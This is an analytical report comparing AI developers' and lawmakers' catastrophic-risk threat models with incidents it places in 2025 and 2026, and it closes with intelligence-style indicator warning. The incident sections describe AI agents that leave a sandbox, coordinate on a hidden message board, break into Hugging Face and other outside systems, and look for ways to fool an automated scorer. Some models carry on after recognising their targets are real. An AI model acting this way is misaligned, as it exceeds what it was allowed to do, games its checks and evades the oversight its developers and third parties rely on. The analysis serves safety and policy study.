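- *Harmful manipulation*: influence operations, election interference and other coordinated campaigns to manipulate the public.
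- *Loss of control*: people can no longer reliably direct, modify or shut down a model. This includes conduct by the model alone that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it.

The bar for severity is much lower than in the older document, at more than 50 deaths or $1 billion of damage in a single incident. But a category can be on this list without having a threshold. OpenAI describes three tiers of ability for each of the other categories but none for manipulation, where it calls its approach exploratory. It would rather watch for influence operations after release than test for them beforehand. There is a good argument for this, since one persuasive leaflet looks much like another, and a covert campaign is recognizable by a pattern across many accounts, which a laboratory test would not show. Still, no test result on manipulation would hold up a release. Nuclear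 weapons have a similar gap, because the category includes them but its two higher tiers describe only biological and chemical threats.

In August 2026 OpenAI said that it was also preparing another version of the older framework, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026). One of its unreleased models had got into outside systems during an internal test. The same month, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* reported early evidence that an upcoming model called Astra might meet the Critical threshold for cybersecurity.

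OpenAI does not seem to have published the new version of its framework by early December 2026. In 2025 it had expected to update the framework before any of its models reached a Critical level. On 1 September 2026, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* announced that Astra was the first to reach a Critical level. It also described the stronger safeguards Astra would need, although OpenAI had not yet updated its general rules.

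### Anthropic's four threat models

The *Risk Report* (February 2026) from Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, assesses the company's activities as a whole against four threat models.

| Threat model | What could happen | Anthropic's rating of the risk |
|---|---|---|
| Sabotage | An AI model with wide access inside an organisation tampers with its systems or decisions, and so makes a later catastrophe more likely | Very low but not negligible |
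| Automated research | AI speeds up research so much that it upsets the balance of power, or AI systems with dangerous goals cause harm themselves | Very low |
| Known types of chemical or biological weapon | Individuals or small groups with limited resources get such a weapon with a model's help | Very low but not negligible |
| New types of chemical or biological weapon | A better-resourced team, perhaps with expert help, makes a weapon that could do far more damage than COVID-19 | Low, with substantial uncertainty |

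Despite its name, the sabotage model also includes innocent mistakes by AI in high-stakes situations. The most obvious absence is cyberattacks, for which OpenAI has a separate threshold. Anthropic studies cyberattacks through a separate team that monitors how criminals use its models.

An appendix lists Anthropic's criteria for choosing threat models. Anthropic looks for threats that combine high potential damage with high likelihood, and in which AI clearly adds to what other technology already makes possible. It compares scenarios with history and gives lower priority to attacks that have been rare or less damaging, unless it has specific reasons to expect AI to change that. It also considers whether work on one threat would help with others, and whether people would get much early warning.

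Anthropic's criteria are looser than OpenAI's and in some ways better. None of them requires a test, so a serious danger that nobody can measure could still be included. Giving priority to threats that arrive without warning also makes sense, because they leave the least time to correct a mistake. Comparing threats with history removes far-fetched scenarios, which waste effort and can make readers take the whole danger less seriously. But CIA analysts used the same reasoning in 1962 when they wrongly judged it unlikely that the Soviet Union would put missiles in Cuba. Anthropic allows an exception when there are specific reasons for one, but this helps only if somebody has already thought of the reason.

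#### The "other pathways" section

Anthropic analyses eight pathways for sabotage. The model might do poor work on safety research, either in general or on chosen projects. It might leave hidden weaknesses in code, poison the training data of its successors, copy itself out of the company, or run unmonitored inside it. It might also carry out sabotage at other AI developers or manipulate decisions in major governments.

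In a short section on "other pathways", Anthropic then acknowledges that there are many more ways for misaligned behaviour to end in catastrophe and that nobody understands the full range well. It claims only that the listed pathways, together with others that have similar risk factors and call for similar safeguards, "cover the vast majority of relevant risk".

This is one of the few places where a developer addresses the unlisted part of a risk. The reasoning is sensible, since a route that nobody listed does little harm if a safeguard built for another route stops it. For example, monitoring a model's code might catch a trick that no one had predicted. But Anthropic doesn't quantify "vast majority" or give separate evidence for it. The claim also covers only the sabotage model, so it is no reassurance about harms outside the four.

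#### The current policy

The version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) that took effect on 8 July has thresholds that match the same four threat models. Every later Risk Report, including the one Anthropic published in August 2026, must cover at least these four and state the criteria the company used to choose its threat models.

The duty to publish selection criteria is easier to meet than the one it replaced in the March 2025 policy, which committed the developer to making a compelling case that no threat model outside the assessment posed a substantial risk. Publishing the criteria is useful because it lets outsiders criticise the selection, but a developer can do it without knowing anything about the threat models left out.

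Like OpenAI, Anthropic tests for less than its thresholds cover. Its threshold for automated research covers energy, robotics, weapons development and AI itself, as fields where very fast progress could be dangerous. For now the company tests only AI research, partly because that is easier to assess and partly because faster AI research would bring on all the other threats sooner. This is close to what Shmuel Bar described in intelligence services as the streetlight effect, the habit of searching where it is easiest to look, although Anthropic does disclose which field it tests.

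Developers leave some routes out of their safeguards because they are too hard to block. Anthropic designed its stronger protections for model weights, the files that contain a trained model, to stop most criminals and corporate spies. The protections don't cover sophisticated insiders or state hackers who target the company specifically, because defending against them would take more investment in security than Anthropic has managed so far. Anthropic did consider these attackers, but a reader who assumes the protections cover every danger will overlook them.

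### Google DeepMind

Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework sets "critical capability levels". To define them, the company analyses the main foreseeable paths to severe harm and identifies the minimum set of abilities a model would need to follow them. This is a very pure form of mechanism-anchored assessment, and it depends on arguing, for each path, that a model could not follow it without those abilities.

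Stelling and colleagues assessed twelve frameworks and found that only Google DeepMind's covered all four of the areas they had suggested: cyberattacks; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; harmful manipulation; and AI that does machine-learning research. The framework also has levels for *instrumental reasoning*, a model's ability to work out steps that would help it escape human control. Google DeepMind sets a level for manipulation, while OpenAI considers manipulation unsuited to tests before release. The two companies disagree about whether such a test is worth having, and evidently about what is measurable.

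### What the law requires

The European Union's Code of Practice gives developers a way to show that they comply with the AI Act. It names four risks that every signatory must assess, the same four that appear in OpenAI's governance framework. It also requires a structured search for other risks to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole.

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, usually called SB 53, has no such open category. Its definition of catastrophic risk has two parts. A single incident has to kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or do more than $1 billion of damage to property. The AI model also has to contribute in one of these ways:

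- It gives expert-level help in making or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon.
- Without meaningful human oversight, it carries out a cyberattack, or does something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it.
- It evades the control of its developer or user.

The dosing error kills far more than 50 people, but no number of deaths would make it a catastrophic risk under SB 53, because the model neither helps anyone make a weapon, nor commits any of the named crimes, nor evades anyone's control. It isn't one of the European Code's four named risks either, but a developer that searches properly for dangers to public health might find it. The Californian definition has the same fault as the insurer's "criminals steal the files", because both include the route in the description of the outcome.

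Lawmakers had some reason not to base the definition on damage alone, because it could then cover any expensive failure of software that contains an AI model. Developers would struggle to tell what they had to plan for.

The table compares what the developers and the two sets of rules cover. For OpenAI it uses the framework of 2025.

| Danger | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google DeepMind | EU Code | SB 53 |
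|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biological and chemical weapons | Thresholds | Thresholds | Covered | Named | Named |
| Nuclear and radiological weapons | Research only | No threshold | Covered | Named | Named |
| Cyberattacks | Thresholds | No threshold | Covered | Named | Named, if the AI acts without meaningful oversight |
| Manipulation | Removed in 2025 | No threshold | Covered | Named | Absent |
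| AI that speeds up AI research | Thresholds | Threshold | Covered | Not one of the four | Absent |
| AI that sabotages or escapes control | Research only | Threshold | Covered in part | Named | Named |
| Risks outside the list | Periodic review of categories | Published criteria for the choice | No committed search | Search required | No search required |

It's too early to say whether the European search requirement leads developers to find additional risks. OpenAI describes "structured processes" for identifying risks but lists only the four that the Code names. A public summary may leave some risks out, and an honest search may find no others, but a developer that did the minimum would produce the same list.

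Penalties may also make companies cautious about what they promise. Stelling and colleagues note that SB 53 allows fines of up to $1 million each time a company violates its own framework, although the law leaves it unclear what counts as a violation. A company that promises to look for unknown dangers could be fined for breaking that promise, and it is harder to know what the promise requires than it would be for a specific biology test.

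### Twelve frameworks scored

Stelling and colleagues at the research organisation SaferAI examined the frameworks of twelve companies, including the three already described and Amazon, Meta, Microsoft, NVIDIA and xAI. They drew up 65 weighted criteria based on risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. One or two researchers scored each framework from 0% to 100% on each criterion, and two others reviewed the scores.

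The median company scored 18%. Anthropic scored highest with 34%, OpenAI scored 33%, and Cohere scored lowest with 8%. A company that matched the best practice among its competitors on every criterion would score 51%, so companies could make up much of their shortfall by adopting commitments that competitors have already made.

Every company scored between 0% and 10% on committing to a process for finding unknown kinds of risk before release. Amazon and G42, a company in Abu Dhabi, suggested that red-teaming might turn up something new, and NVIDIA said that it might test for "emerging risks", but no company described a search meant to find new risks. Meta scored 50% on its internal process for watching for new risks after release and 75% on feeding them back into its assessments. Most of the others scored 10% or less on both.

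The companies also say little about what they leave out. Only Anthropic, OpenAI and G42 scored above 10% for explaining their exclusions. Cohere openly excludes nuclear and radiological risks, and AI that replicates itself, because it says research into them is immature and often lacks clear threat models. Those gaps explain why the size of a risk is unknown, but Cohere treats them as grounds for leaving the risk out.

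These scores measure written promises. A company might search hard for new dangers without saying so in its framework. As a possible example, Stelling and colleagues note that Anthropic described open-ended red-teaming in 2022 but got no credit for it because its framework didn't mention it. A company could also score well for promising a poor process, since they didn't judge the quality of the processes. They scored Anthropic's policy of May 2025, which the company has since rewritten, and SaferAI had helped G42 write the framework that came third. The exact percentages therefore deserve little weight. Hardly any of the twelve companies' frameworks for managing catastrophic risk mentioned looking for risks the company hadn't thought of, and this result is more reliable because it doesn't depend on fine judgements between 25% and 50%.

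### The case for a short list

Developers keep their lists short partly because a test needs a defined task. An examiner can ask a model to correct a failed laboratory procedure and have a biologist mark the answer, but can't write such a test for a catastrophic harm that nobody has thought of. This is the rationale for OpenAI's requirement that a risk be measurable.

Effort is also limited, and Anthropic argues that studying a few risks closely produces sturdier safeguards and analysis than spreading effort thinly over many. It also argues that some of the results carry over to other risks. Evidence on foiled terrorist plots supports this argument, since the police stopped attacks with precise information about particular people and plans. Anthropic has separate research on risks it leaves off the list, such as suicide and self-harm, effects on jobs, and models that flatter their users.

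Outsiders can find out whether a company ran a named test before a release, but they would find it much harder to judge whether it had searched "adequately" for unknown dangers. A company might meet a loosely worded duty to search with one afternoon's workshop a year. Stelling and colleagues criticise the frameworks for phrases such as "may consider" and "as appropriate", which commit a company to nothing in particular, and a duty to look for unknown dangers could easily add more of them.

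I accept all of this as a case for testing a short list of risks, but it does not show that the risks off the list are small. Collman, Rogero and Brewer make this objection in *Existing Safety Frameworks Imply Unreasonable Confidence*. Their paper is part of a series published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which has long warned that advanced AI could cause human extinction, though they speak only for themselves. They compare AI development to crossing a minefield. They say a framework should help a company avoid the mines it can detect, get better at detecting them, and avoid the ones it can't yet detect. In the five frameworks they reviewed, they found attempts at the first and sometimes the second, but the third was largely absent.

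Persuasion is the best example Collman and colleagues give. In its March 2025 policy, Anthropic said it did not yet understand highly persuasive AI well enough to include it in its commitments. They reply that a well-supported estimate putting the risk below some small figure would justify leaving persuasion out, but a lack of understanding would not. Their argument seems right, and it applies equally to Cohere's exclusions and to the classified part of OpenAI's reasoning about nuclear weapons.

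They also describe a practice at oil companies that AI developers could copy. These companies often separate "known" risks, which they have documented and a manager has accepted or planned for, from "unknown" risks, which they had not expected. Investigators of accidents and near misses then try to move risks from the second group to the first.

The main demand from Collman and colleagues is harder to meet. They want each developer to estimate the total risk from its work, including risk from threats nobody has thought of, and to stop if the total exceeds the benefits. The Reactor Safety Study shows how much confidence people can place in a doubtful number. Collman and colleagues answer that a guess is better than no estimate, provided the developer keeps updating it. A published guess would at least stop readers from treating the unlisted risk as zero.

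The suggestion that covering 99% of the possible lines of attack can mean stopping only 1% of attacks goes too far. It would be true if nearly every attacker found the remaining gap, because almost all of the risk would then move to the unlisted routes. That is a reasonable fear about a very capable AI system looking for a way out, but not about an accident like the dosing error.

Some of the criticism is also out of date. Collman and colleagues reviewed OpenAI's 2023 framework, which came before its five criteria and Research Categories, and an Anthropic policy that came before the Risk Reports. Both companies now say more about how they choose. With little extra work, they could keep the short list for tests and publish a second list of the harms they considered but left off, saying whether each was too unlikely, impossible to test, too expensive to defend against, or covered by another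 policy. OpenAI's explanation for nuclear weapons already comes close to this. For persuasion, OpenAI would only have to add which criterion wasn't met.

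## AI harms of 2025 and 2026 compared with the threat models in force

By the end of 2026, AI had contributed to enough real harm to check some of the developers' lists of dangers against events. The check involves comparing what a developer wrote before an incident with the actor, means, target, timing and cause of what happened, then determining whether any difference made a test, threshold or safeguard fail. The most useful incident for this purpose began in an internal OpenAI test meant to measure one of the dangers on the company's list.

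### The warnings before the Hugging Face breach

In July 2026, AI agents belonging to OpenAI broke into parts of the systems of Hugging Face, which runs a platform for sharing AI models and datasets. Nobody had told them to do this. The agents were taking ExploitGym, a test of how well a model can find and exploit weaknesses in software. OpenAI uses such tests to decide what safeguards a model needs before release. According to OpenAI's technical report on the incident, the company had switched off some of the usual safeguards so that the results would reflect the models' full ability. A sandbox was supposed to keep the agents off the internet. Most of the activity came from a research model that OpenAI had trained to be persistent and to work with other agents, and never meant to release. GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI sells to customers in a more restricted form, played a smaller part.

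The first signs came in May, while OpenAI was training several research models. Some agents couldn't complete their tasks because they couldn't access the files they needed. They began leaving notes for one another on a shared internal service, and by 26 May some had accessed the internet without permission. At about that time, an internal team saw an agent using the service as a message board, as well as instances of forbidden internet access.

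On 27 June a monitoring tool flagged activity inside the research network. Staff traced it to an ExploitGym run and worked out that the agents were using the shared service as a message board and as a way into the wider network. They advised that the run did not need to stop.

A week later, heavy use by the agents made the service fail. OpenAI opened a security incident on 5 July and found signs that the service had been taken over. It closed the security holes it knew about and rebuilt the service, which also wiped the message board. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the leaders responsible for the response did not know about the message board or realise why the agents' communication mattered. The tests resumed on 7 July.

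By 8 July the agents were back on the internet and had a new message board. Between 11 and 13 July they broke into Hugging Face's production systems, where they ran their own commands on 41 servers and copied four private collections of code.

OpenAI learned of the breach from Hugging Face, which disclosed on 16 July that an AI agent had compromised its infrastructure. The next day OpenAI, as a customer, asked whether its own data was affected. On 19 July OpenAI's monitoring flagged unusual activity in its internal systems, but at first nobody connected this with Hugging Face. On 20 July, staff found Hugging Face login details among files the agents had stored, and Hugging Face recognised some that it had already replaced after the intrusion. OpenAI announced its involvement on 21 July.

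Part of this was a failure to pass information on, as at Pearl Harbor. But the staff who handled the alert of 27 June understood much of what was happening and still let the run continue. OpenAI doesn't explain why. A real attack may have looked to them like part of the test, since a hacking test is supposed to produce attacks. Egypt's troop movements similarly looked like another exercise to Israelis who had watched years of them. OpenAI concedes in its blog post that some early signals "should have triggered an earlier response", though its technical report, published the same day, says only that they "could have".

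The delay may also have made the research model worse. Part of its training took place while agents had a message board and internet access that OpenAI had not intended them to have. OpenAI later found that serious forms of unauthorised communication became more common during one of the training runs that contributed to the model. The May lapse may therefore have been both a warning of the July breach and a cause of it.

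### What the independent investigation adds

OpenAI asked METR, which evaluates AI models, and Redwood Research, which studies AI safety, to examine the agents' behaviour. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) estimates that roughly 1,200 agents sent more than 70,000 messages and files on the main message board. About 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face.

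Many of these agents had impossible tasks. Before the incident, OpenAI's models had never produced a correct answer to 198 of the test's 898 tasks, and those 198 accounted for 93% of the tasks discussed on the message board. The agents soon worked out how to generate the answers without solving the tasks. But their written reasoning shows that they expected the automated scorer to check how they got the answers, so they looked for ways to fool it.

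Early coverage, such as Fortune's *OpenAI's rogue hacking incident was a warning shot* (2026), described the attack as an attempt to steal the test's answers. METR concludes that the agents were mainly trying to find out how the scorer worked. The scorer OpenAI was using didn't make the check they were guarding against, so the attack could not have improved their results. Some agents refused to take part and wrote that the activity was unethical or outside their task.

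The investigators read or sampled about 1,300 transcripts that included the agents' reasoning, which is good evidence about what the agents did. But the transcripts were so long that the investigators delegated much of the analysis to AI agents, which they describe as often unreliable. OpenAI could also redact non-public information, though METR reports that any redaction important to the conclusions is noted in the text.

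There is much less independent evidence about the warnings. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reported that OpenAI had asked for a review of only 7 to 13 July. METR gives the official start date as 26 June, but almost every transcript it reviewed was from 7 July or later, and its remit excluded OpenAI's own investigation. The account of what staff noticed in May and June therefore comes from OpenAI, with help from advisers it hired.

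### How far OpenAI had foreseen the breach

Two OpenAI policies, the *Preparedness Framework* of 2025 and the governance framework of May 2026, were in force that July. Both treated hacking mainly as something people would do with a model's help. The newer one describes the danger as enabling large attacks, for example by making them easier for malicious actors. But no malicious person directed the agents that attacked Hugging Face. The agents were trying to pass a test, and they chose the company because they inferred that it might hold material related to it.

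The difference in timing probably mattered most. Under the 2025 framework, safeguards against misuse have to be ready before a model's release. OpenAI also requires safeguards against misaligned models when it uses a strong hacking model internally on a large scale, but it isn't clear that a test counts as such use. The 2026 framework covers internal models only "in some cases".

OpenAI's monitoring had a similar gap. Before the breach, OpenAI used automated monitors to check the models' reasoning in many training runs and most internal coding work, but not in these tests. The tests also lacked the instructions and automatic reviews that protect customers. OpenAI later measured how readily a model compromised infrastructure during ExploitGym and found that ChatGPT's normal setup could reduce this tendency more than 100-fold.

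OpenAI also says that its current monitors would have alerted the security team more than a day before the breach. That estimate may be too favourable, since OpenAI improved its monitoring knowing about this incident. Still, the incident supports the complaint about mechanism-anchored assessment. OpenAI gave capable agents hacking tasks and removed safeguards to find out how much a model could help criminals, and this led to a real breach with no criminal involved.

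There is a good case, though, that the list of threats was adequate and that the failures were in the sandbox, the monitoring and the response. OpenAI had warned in 2025 that a model might get past its sandbox. Its Research Category for long-range autonomy included a cyberattack without human direction as an example, and its description of Critical hacking ability included attacks on OpenAI's own infrastructure. The 2026 framework's definition of loss of control includes evading a developer's controls. OpenAI had also built the sandbox partly to prevent unauthorised connections to the internet. Fortune noted that safety researchers had been giving warnings for years.

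Even so, one of the investigators titled an essay *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*. That surprise is consistent with the earlier warnings, which covered the problem but not how it would arise. OpenAI had written about models that escape a sandbox and models that attack without direction, but apparently not about hundreds of supposedly separate agents jointly attacking another company over a test score.

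The threat models had listed the danger, and the problem seems to have been where they placed it. They set thresholds for help given to human hackers but treated attacks without human direction as a subject for research. Similarly, an air raid had headed the list of dangers at Pearl Harbor without shaping the daily orders. The threat models had treated human direction as a necessary condition for sophisticated attacks, which it turned out not to be. In its technical report, OpenAI says that organisations should "no longer assume that sophisticated cyber operations require continuous human direction".

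The breach also had features of both an accident and an attack. Nobody intended it, but after OpenAI closed the known holes on 5 and 6 July and restarted the tests on 7 July, the agents found new ones by 8 July. Accidents don't usually recur by a new route once the first is blocked. It therefore makes sense to treat capable agents under pressure to finish a task like attackers when estimating how much risk shifts to other routes after a safeguard blocks one.

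### Anthropic's test incidents

OpenAI's announcement prompted Anthropic to check its own hacking tests. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes a review of 141,006 runs in which a Claude model could have reached the internet. In six of those runs, Claude had broken into real systems, which belonged to a total of three outside organisations. Anthropic managed to reach two of them, and neither had noticed anything.

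In each case Anthropic had told the model that it was in a simulation without internet access. The model did have access, because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, the outside firm that built the test environment. Anthropic therefore blamed the misconfigured environment more than the models. It also contrasted the incidents with OpenAI's, in which models had broken out of a sandbox, because Claude had used an open connection and each run involved a single model working alone.

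The models responded differently to signs that their targets were real:

- Claude Opus 4.7 recognised that it was attacking a real company and carried on.
- Claude Mythos 5 reasoned early on that its plan would be unacceptable on the real internet, but then persuaded itself that everything was simulated. It published harmful software that 15 real systems installed.
- An internal research model eventually concluded that its target was real and stopped.

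In a later assessment, Anthropic added a fourth incident, from January 2026, which its first search had missed. It also now thinks its first explanation relied too heavily on what the models wrote about their own beliefs. When researchers reran Mythos 5 from points within the incident and made it clearer that the internet was real, the model still took harmful actions and stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Anthropic now attributes the incidents to biased reasoning and recklessness as well as poor isolation, though it still believes proper isolation would have prevented them.

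An incident at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, supports the revision. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) reports that Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions on the internet during a test there. The testers had given it internet access on purpose, so a connection left open by mistake can't explain the case.

Anthropic's February 2026 risk report had no threat model for cyberattacks, but two parts of its sabotage threat model came close to covering these. One was *self-exfiltration*, in which a model copies its own weights to an outside computer and continues to run there, but Claude did not copy itself anywhere. The other was innocent mistakes in high-stakes situations. That fits Anthropic's original explanation well, but Mythos 5's conduct is hard to call innocent under the revised one. The report also described sabotage as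 happening inside the organisation using the AI, whereas these victims were outsiders.

The February report mainly assessed Claude Opus 4.6. An early version of that model had already broken into outside systems in January, but Anthropic didn't discover this until months after it published the report. Anthropic had written that, even where it had no direct monitoring, it would expect to hear about many highly consequential incidents from affected users. The January incidents were not that serious, so they don't refute this claim, but they make it less reassuring because they show that victims can fail to notice a break-in.

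Anthropic had also been working on security for months. In April it began a company-wide effort to tighten access to model weights and customer data, and it moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy. Anthropic admits that "what this work missed was evaluations", especially those run by third parties. This is the strongest evidence in the Anthropic case for the thesis that harms arrive by unexpected routes, because the company was strengthening its own systems while its models reached systems belonging to unrelated parties from a partner's test environment.

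Anthropic's tests of model behaviour had also never included the setting in which the harm occurred, a hacking exercise that mixed signs of simulation with signs of reality and had no solution within the permitted area. Anthropic had seen milder forms of the same recklessness and biased reasoning in earlier models, and it doesn't regard the incidents as a new kind of misalignment.

Anthropic has since added such an exercise to its tests. OpenAI now requires monitoring of reasoning whenever it gives tools to a model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol during training or testing. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported that OpenAI had also paused some training for two weeks and kept its largest planned run on hold. These are sensible responses, but a test modelled on the last incident can only help if the next one is similar, and OpenAI warns that future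 incidents may not be.

### Harm to people who use chatbots

Since 2025, bereaved families and others have sued OpenAI, alleging that ChatGPT reinforced users' delusions and that it encouraged suicide or failed to discourage it. The courts may reject some of these claims. OpenAI has meanwhile added protections for teenagers and people in distress.

Neither of OpenAI's frameworks has a category for harm to users' mental health. The nearest is "harmful manipulation" in the 2026 framework, but OpenAI's examples are all campaigns to sway the public. A chatbot that agrees with one person's delusions in a private conversation can harm that person without anyone having planned it.

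OpenAI's leaders knew that models might affect mental health. In December 2025, its chief executive, Sam Altman, named this possible effect among the challenges when he advertised for a Head of Preparedness, who runs the company's Preparedness Framework (CIOL, *OpenAI seeks Head of Preparedness as AI risks move center stage*). The governance framework that OpenAI published five months later still didn't include it.

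OpenAI can reasonably reply that these frameworks are meant for catastrophes and that it has other safeguards for smaller harms. The lawsuits are therefore weak evidence about harms that arrive by unexpected routes, but better evidence about how a developer decides which outcomes its framework covers.

The main difficulty is how to count harms that happen one person at a time. Suppose a billion people use a chatbot and it contributes to the death of one in a million of them. A thousand people die, but each death is a separate event, so they would not meet the 2026 framework's description of more than 50 deaths "arising from a single incident". The 2025 framework's threshold is thousands of deaths or grave injuries, which don't have to happen together. Even then, someone would have to add up the individual cases to notice that they had passed the threshold.

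### The attacks that came largely as forecast

Other developments in 2026 matched the frameworks much better. In 2025 OpenAI had warned that a model with High hacking ability could automate existing kinds of cyberattack and increase their number. In its first public statement on the Hugging Face breach, OpenAI said it expected such incidents to become more common. In Axios' *OpenAI's Hugging Face hack is a cybersecurity warning shot* (2026), Chris Krebs, a former head of the American government's cybersecurity agency, urged security managers to warn their boards immediately.

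The attacks increased within months, and by the autumn of 2026 people were using AI agents for them much as OpenAI had expected. The forecast was right about who would attack, roughly how, and why. In August OpenAI had also advised organisations to assume that criminals' attacks would be more sophisticated than the one on Hugging Face, but the forecast of more attacks doesn't depend on that prediction.

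A correct forecast also doesn't guarantee that the developer's safeguards will work. OpenAI can train its models to refuse a criminal's request and can close the criminal's account, but neither measure stops someone who uses another organisation's model. In August OpenAI expected many outside models, including open-source ones, to reach comparable abilities soon. The 2025 framework partly allowed for this by also calling on OpenAI to contribute to better cyberdefence, which helps whichever model the attacker uses.

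### The cases compared

These cases can't show how often developers expect the wrong route. There are in effect only four, and they are included here because somebody disclosed them or sued. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* reports that METR has documented 44 cases of misbehaviour by large companies' AI agents, such as defying a user's wishes, escaping from a test or fabricating results. Other incidents probably remain unknown. Anthropic found its own only because OpenAI's disclosure prompted it to check, and two of its victims had noticed nothing.

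This selection of incidents probably favours surprises. A break-in by a company's own test agents attracts more attention than a chatbot refusing a criminal's request, and a safeguard that deters an attack may leave no incident to count. The absence of an AI-assisted biological attack therefore doesn't show that the biological threat models were wrong. The safeguards may have worked, the AI models may not have been useful enough, or nobody may have seriously tried.

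None of these cases was a catastrophe of the size that OpenAI's 2025 framework addresses, so they may be a poor guide to how larger harms would arise. The table's chatbot entries describe what the lawsuits allege.

| Point | Breach of Hugging Face | Anthropic's test incidents | Harm to chatbot users | Attacks in autumn 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| On the developer's list? | Partly: help for hackers had thresholds, but undirected attacks did not | Partly: self-exfiltration and innocent mistakes, but no threat model for cyberattacks | No: the nearest category was political manipulation | Yes, with thresholds |
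| Actor | Expected: criminals using a model. Came: OpenAI's own test agents | Expected: a model with wide access inside an organisation. Came: single models in a partner's tests | Expected: people running campaigns. Came: a chatbot talking with one user | Criminals, as expected |
| Means | Expected: attacks with a model's help. Came: an attack by hundreds of agents that OpenAI had meant to keep apart | Expected: tampering with research or code, or copying weights. Came: simple break-ins over an open connection | Expected: coordinated influence. Came: private conversation | Cyberattacks with the help of AI agents, as expected |
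| Target | Expected: well-defended or critical systems. Came: a company that might hold test material | Expected: AI developers and governments. Came: unrelated organisations | Expected: public opinion and elections. Came: the users | Organisations generally, as expected |
| Timing or stage | Expected: mainly after release. Came: during internal tests | Expected: during ordinary work. Came: during tests, mostly before release | After release, as expected | After release, as expected |
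| Cause | Expected: mainly intent. Came: agents' efforts to pass a test | Expected: dangerous goals or innocent mistakes. Came: poor isolation, biased reasoning and recklessness | Expected: intent. Came: harm that needed no plan | Intent, as expected |
| Did a difference defeat a safeguard? | Yes: OpenAI didn't run its monitors on these tests | Yes: the security work had missed tests by third parties | Unclear: OpenAI had other protections, and the lawsuits dispute whether they were adequate | Unclear: a developer's safeguards cover only its own models, and attackers can use others |

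## How indicator-based warning works and its record in intelligence

Before the breach of Hugging Face, OpenAI staff noticed that agents were using a shared service as a message board, and let the test continue. A strange observation is easier to act on if someone has decided in advance what it could be a sign of. American intelligence agencies have worked this way since about 1948, when they began to list the steps the Soviet Union might take before starting a war. The method is called "indications and warning".

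Cynthia Grabo, an American government analyst, specialised in indicator-based warning for about thirty years. Her book *Anticipating Surprise* (Grabo, 2002) sets out the method. She first wrote the text in the early 1970s as a classified textbook.

### From an imagined attack to a list of signs

The analyst begins by supposing that a country has decided to attack, then works out what it would have to do first. At a minimum it must supply its forces, move them or put them on alert, and give the order. The analyst turns these steps into a list of observable signs. "Mobilisation" is too broad to look for, so the list may break it into a dozen separate actions. Grabo names three sources for the entries: logic and long historical precedent, the country's military doctrine, and what it did in its last war or crisis.

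An *indicator* is a step that the analyst expects a country to take, or thinks it might take, before an attack. An *indication* is evidence of what the country is actually doing. "The army calls up reservists" is an indicator, and a report that reservists in a border town left for their barracks on Tuesday is an indication. A fact, a rumour or even the absence of something can be an indication if it gives some insight into the enemy's plans, whether or not it is on a list of indicators. This matters because, in Grabo's experience, every crisis brings developments that nobody had put on a list.

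The list then goes to the people who collect intelligence. Grabo admits that many of them leave it in the safe, and thinks analysts learn most from having to write it. She writes that ticking off entries "has never produced warning, and it never will". Even in a major crisis, only a small share of the events on a long list will happen, and collectors will see only some of those.

The analyst has to judge the evidence as a whole. Grabo recommends a chronology that records each development under the date it happened, which may be months before anyone reported it. If a change in propaganda turns out to have coincided with a secret call-up, the same decision may have caused both. She also asks how rare each development is, including in crises that ended peacefully. Countries often hold exercises, but they hardly ever mobilise completely or give field commanders authority over nuclear weapons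 unless they expect to fight. The analyst should also distinguish signs that are absent from signs that nobody was in a position to see.

Finally, Grabo offers five questions about the adversary:

1. Are its leaders committed to the objective?
2. Could force achieve the objective, at least in part?
3. Does it have enough force, or is it building enough?
4. Has it run out of political options?
5. Is the risk tolerable?

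Five yeses make an attack likely, and each "no" makes it less so.

### The route built into the list

Those questions led to the wrong conclusion about Egypt in 1973. Israel and the United States thought that Egypt lacked the strength to win and that the risk was too high, so the answers to the third and fifth questions seemed to be "no". But Grabo points out that President Sadat expected even an unsuccessful attack to bring the political result he wanted. Like the Concept, these answers were based on a larger war than the one he was planning.

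Analysts make most indicator lists by starting with a scenario and writing down its steps, so if the attack comes by another route, many of those steps never happen. In 1961, for example, East Germans were leaving for the West through Berlin in enormous numbers, and Western analysts expected the authorities to act. The signs suggested that East Germany would block access to Berlin from the surrounding countryside. Instead, early on 13 August, it closed the border between the eastern and western sectors inside the city. Grabo often complains that people ignored good indications, but can't find any that they ignored here. The analysts had also been confident that a plan would leak, because their sources in East Berlin were thought to be better than those anywhere else in the communist world.

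One way round the problem is to watch for signs that many routes share. Almost any large attack, wherever it falls, requires troops and supplies, and Grabo considers an extraordinary build-up of force the best single indication of intent. But analysts can infer little from a build-up about what will follow, since it could be preparation for an invasion, a threat meant to win concessions, a defence against an expected attack or an exercise.

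The insurer from earlier sections would face the same choice. Repeated attempts to break into its website point towards an outside thief, but watching for them would never reveal the clerk with a password. A large transfer of customer files out of the company could reveal either of them, but it doesn't show which one is responsible, and it looks much like the monthly delivery to the printing firm.

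Shared signs can also be hard to see. In 1962 the Soviet Union sent thousands of troops and several missile regiments to Cuba, and no rumour of their departure reached the West. American intelligence noticed something unusual only because the force had to travel by ship.

### Czechoslovakia, 1968

In spring 1968 the Soviet Union began preparing to invade Czechoslovakia, whose reforming government it feared would slip out of communist control. Some of the units that later invaded mobilised and moved to the border on 7 and 8 May. By about 1 August the deployments looked largely complete, and American intelligence concluded that the Soviet forces were highly ready to invade. Grabo answers "yes" to all five of her questions for this case.

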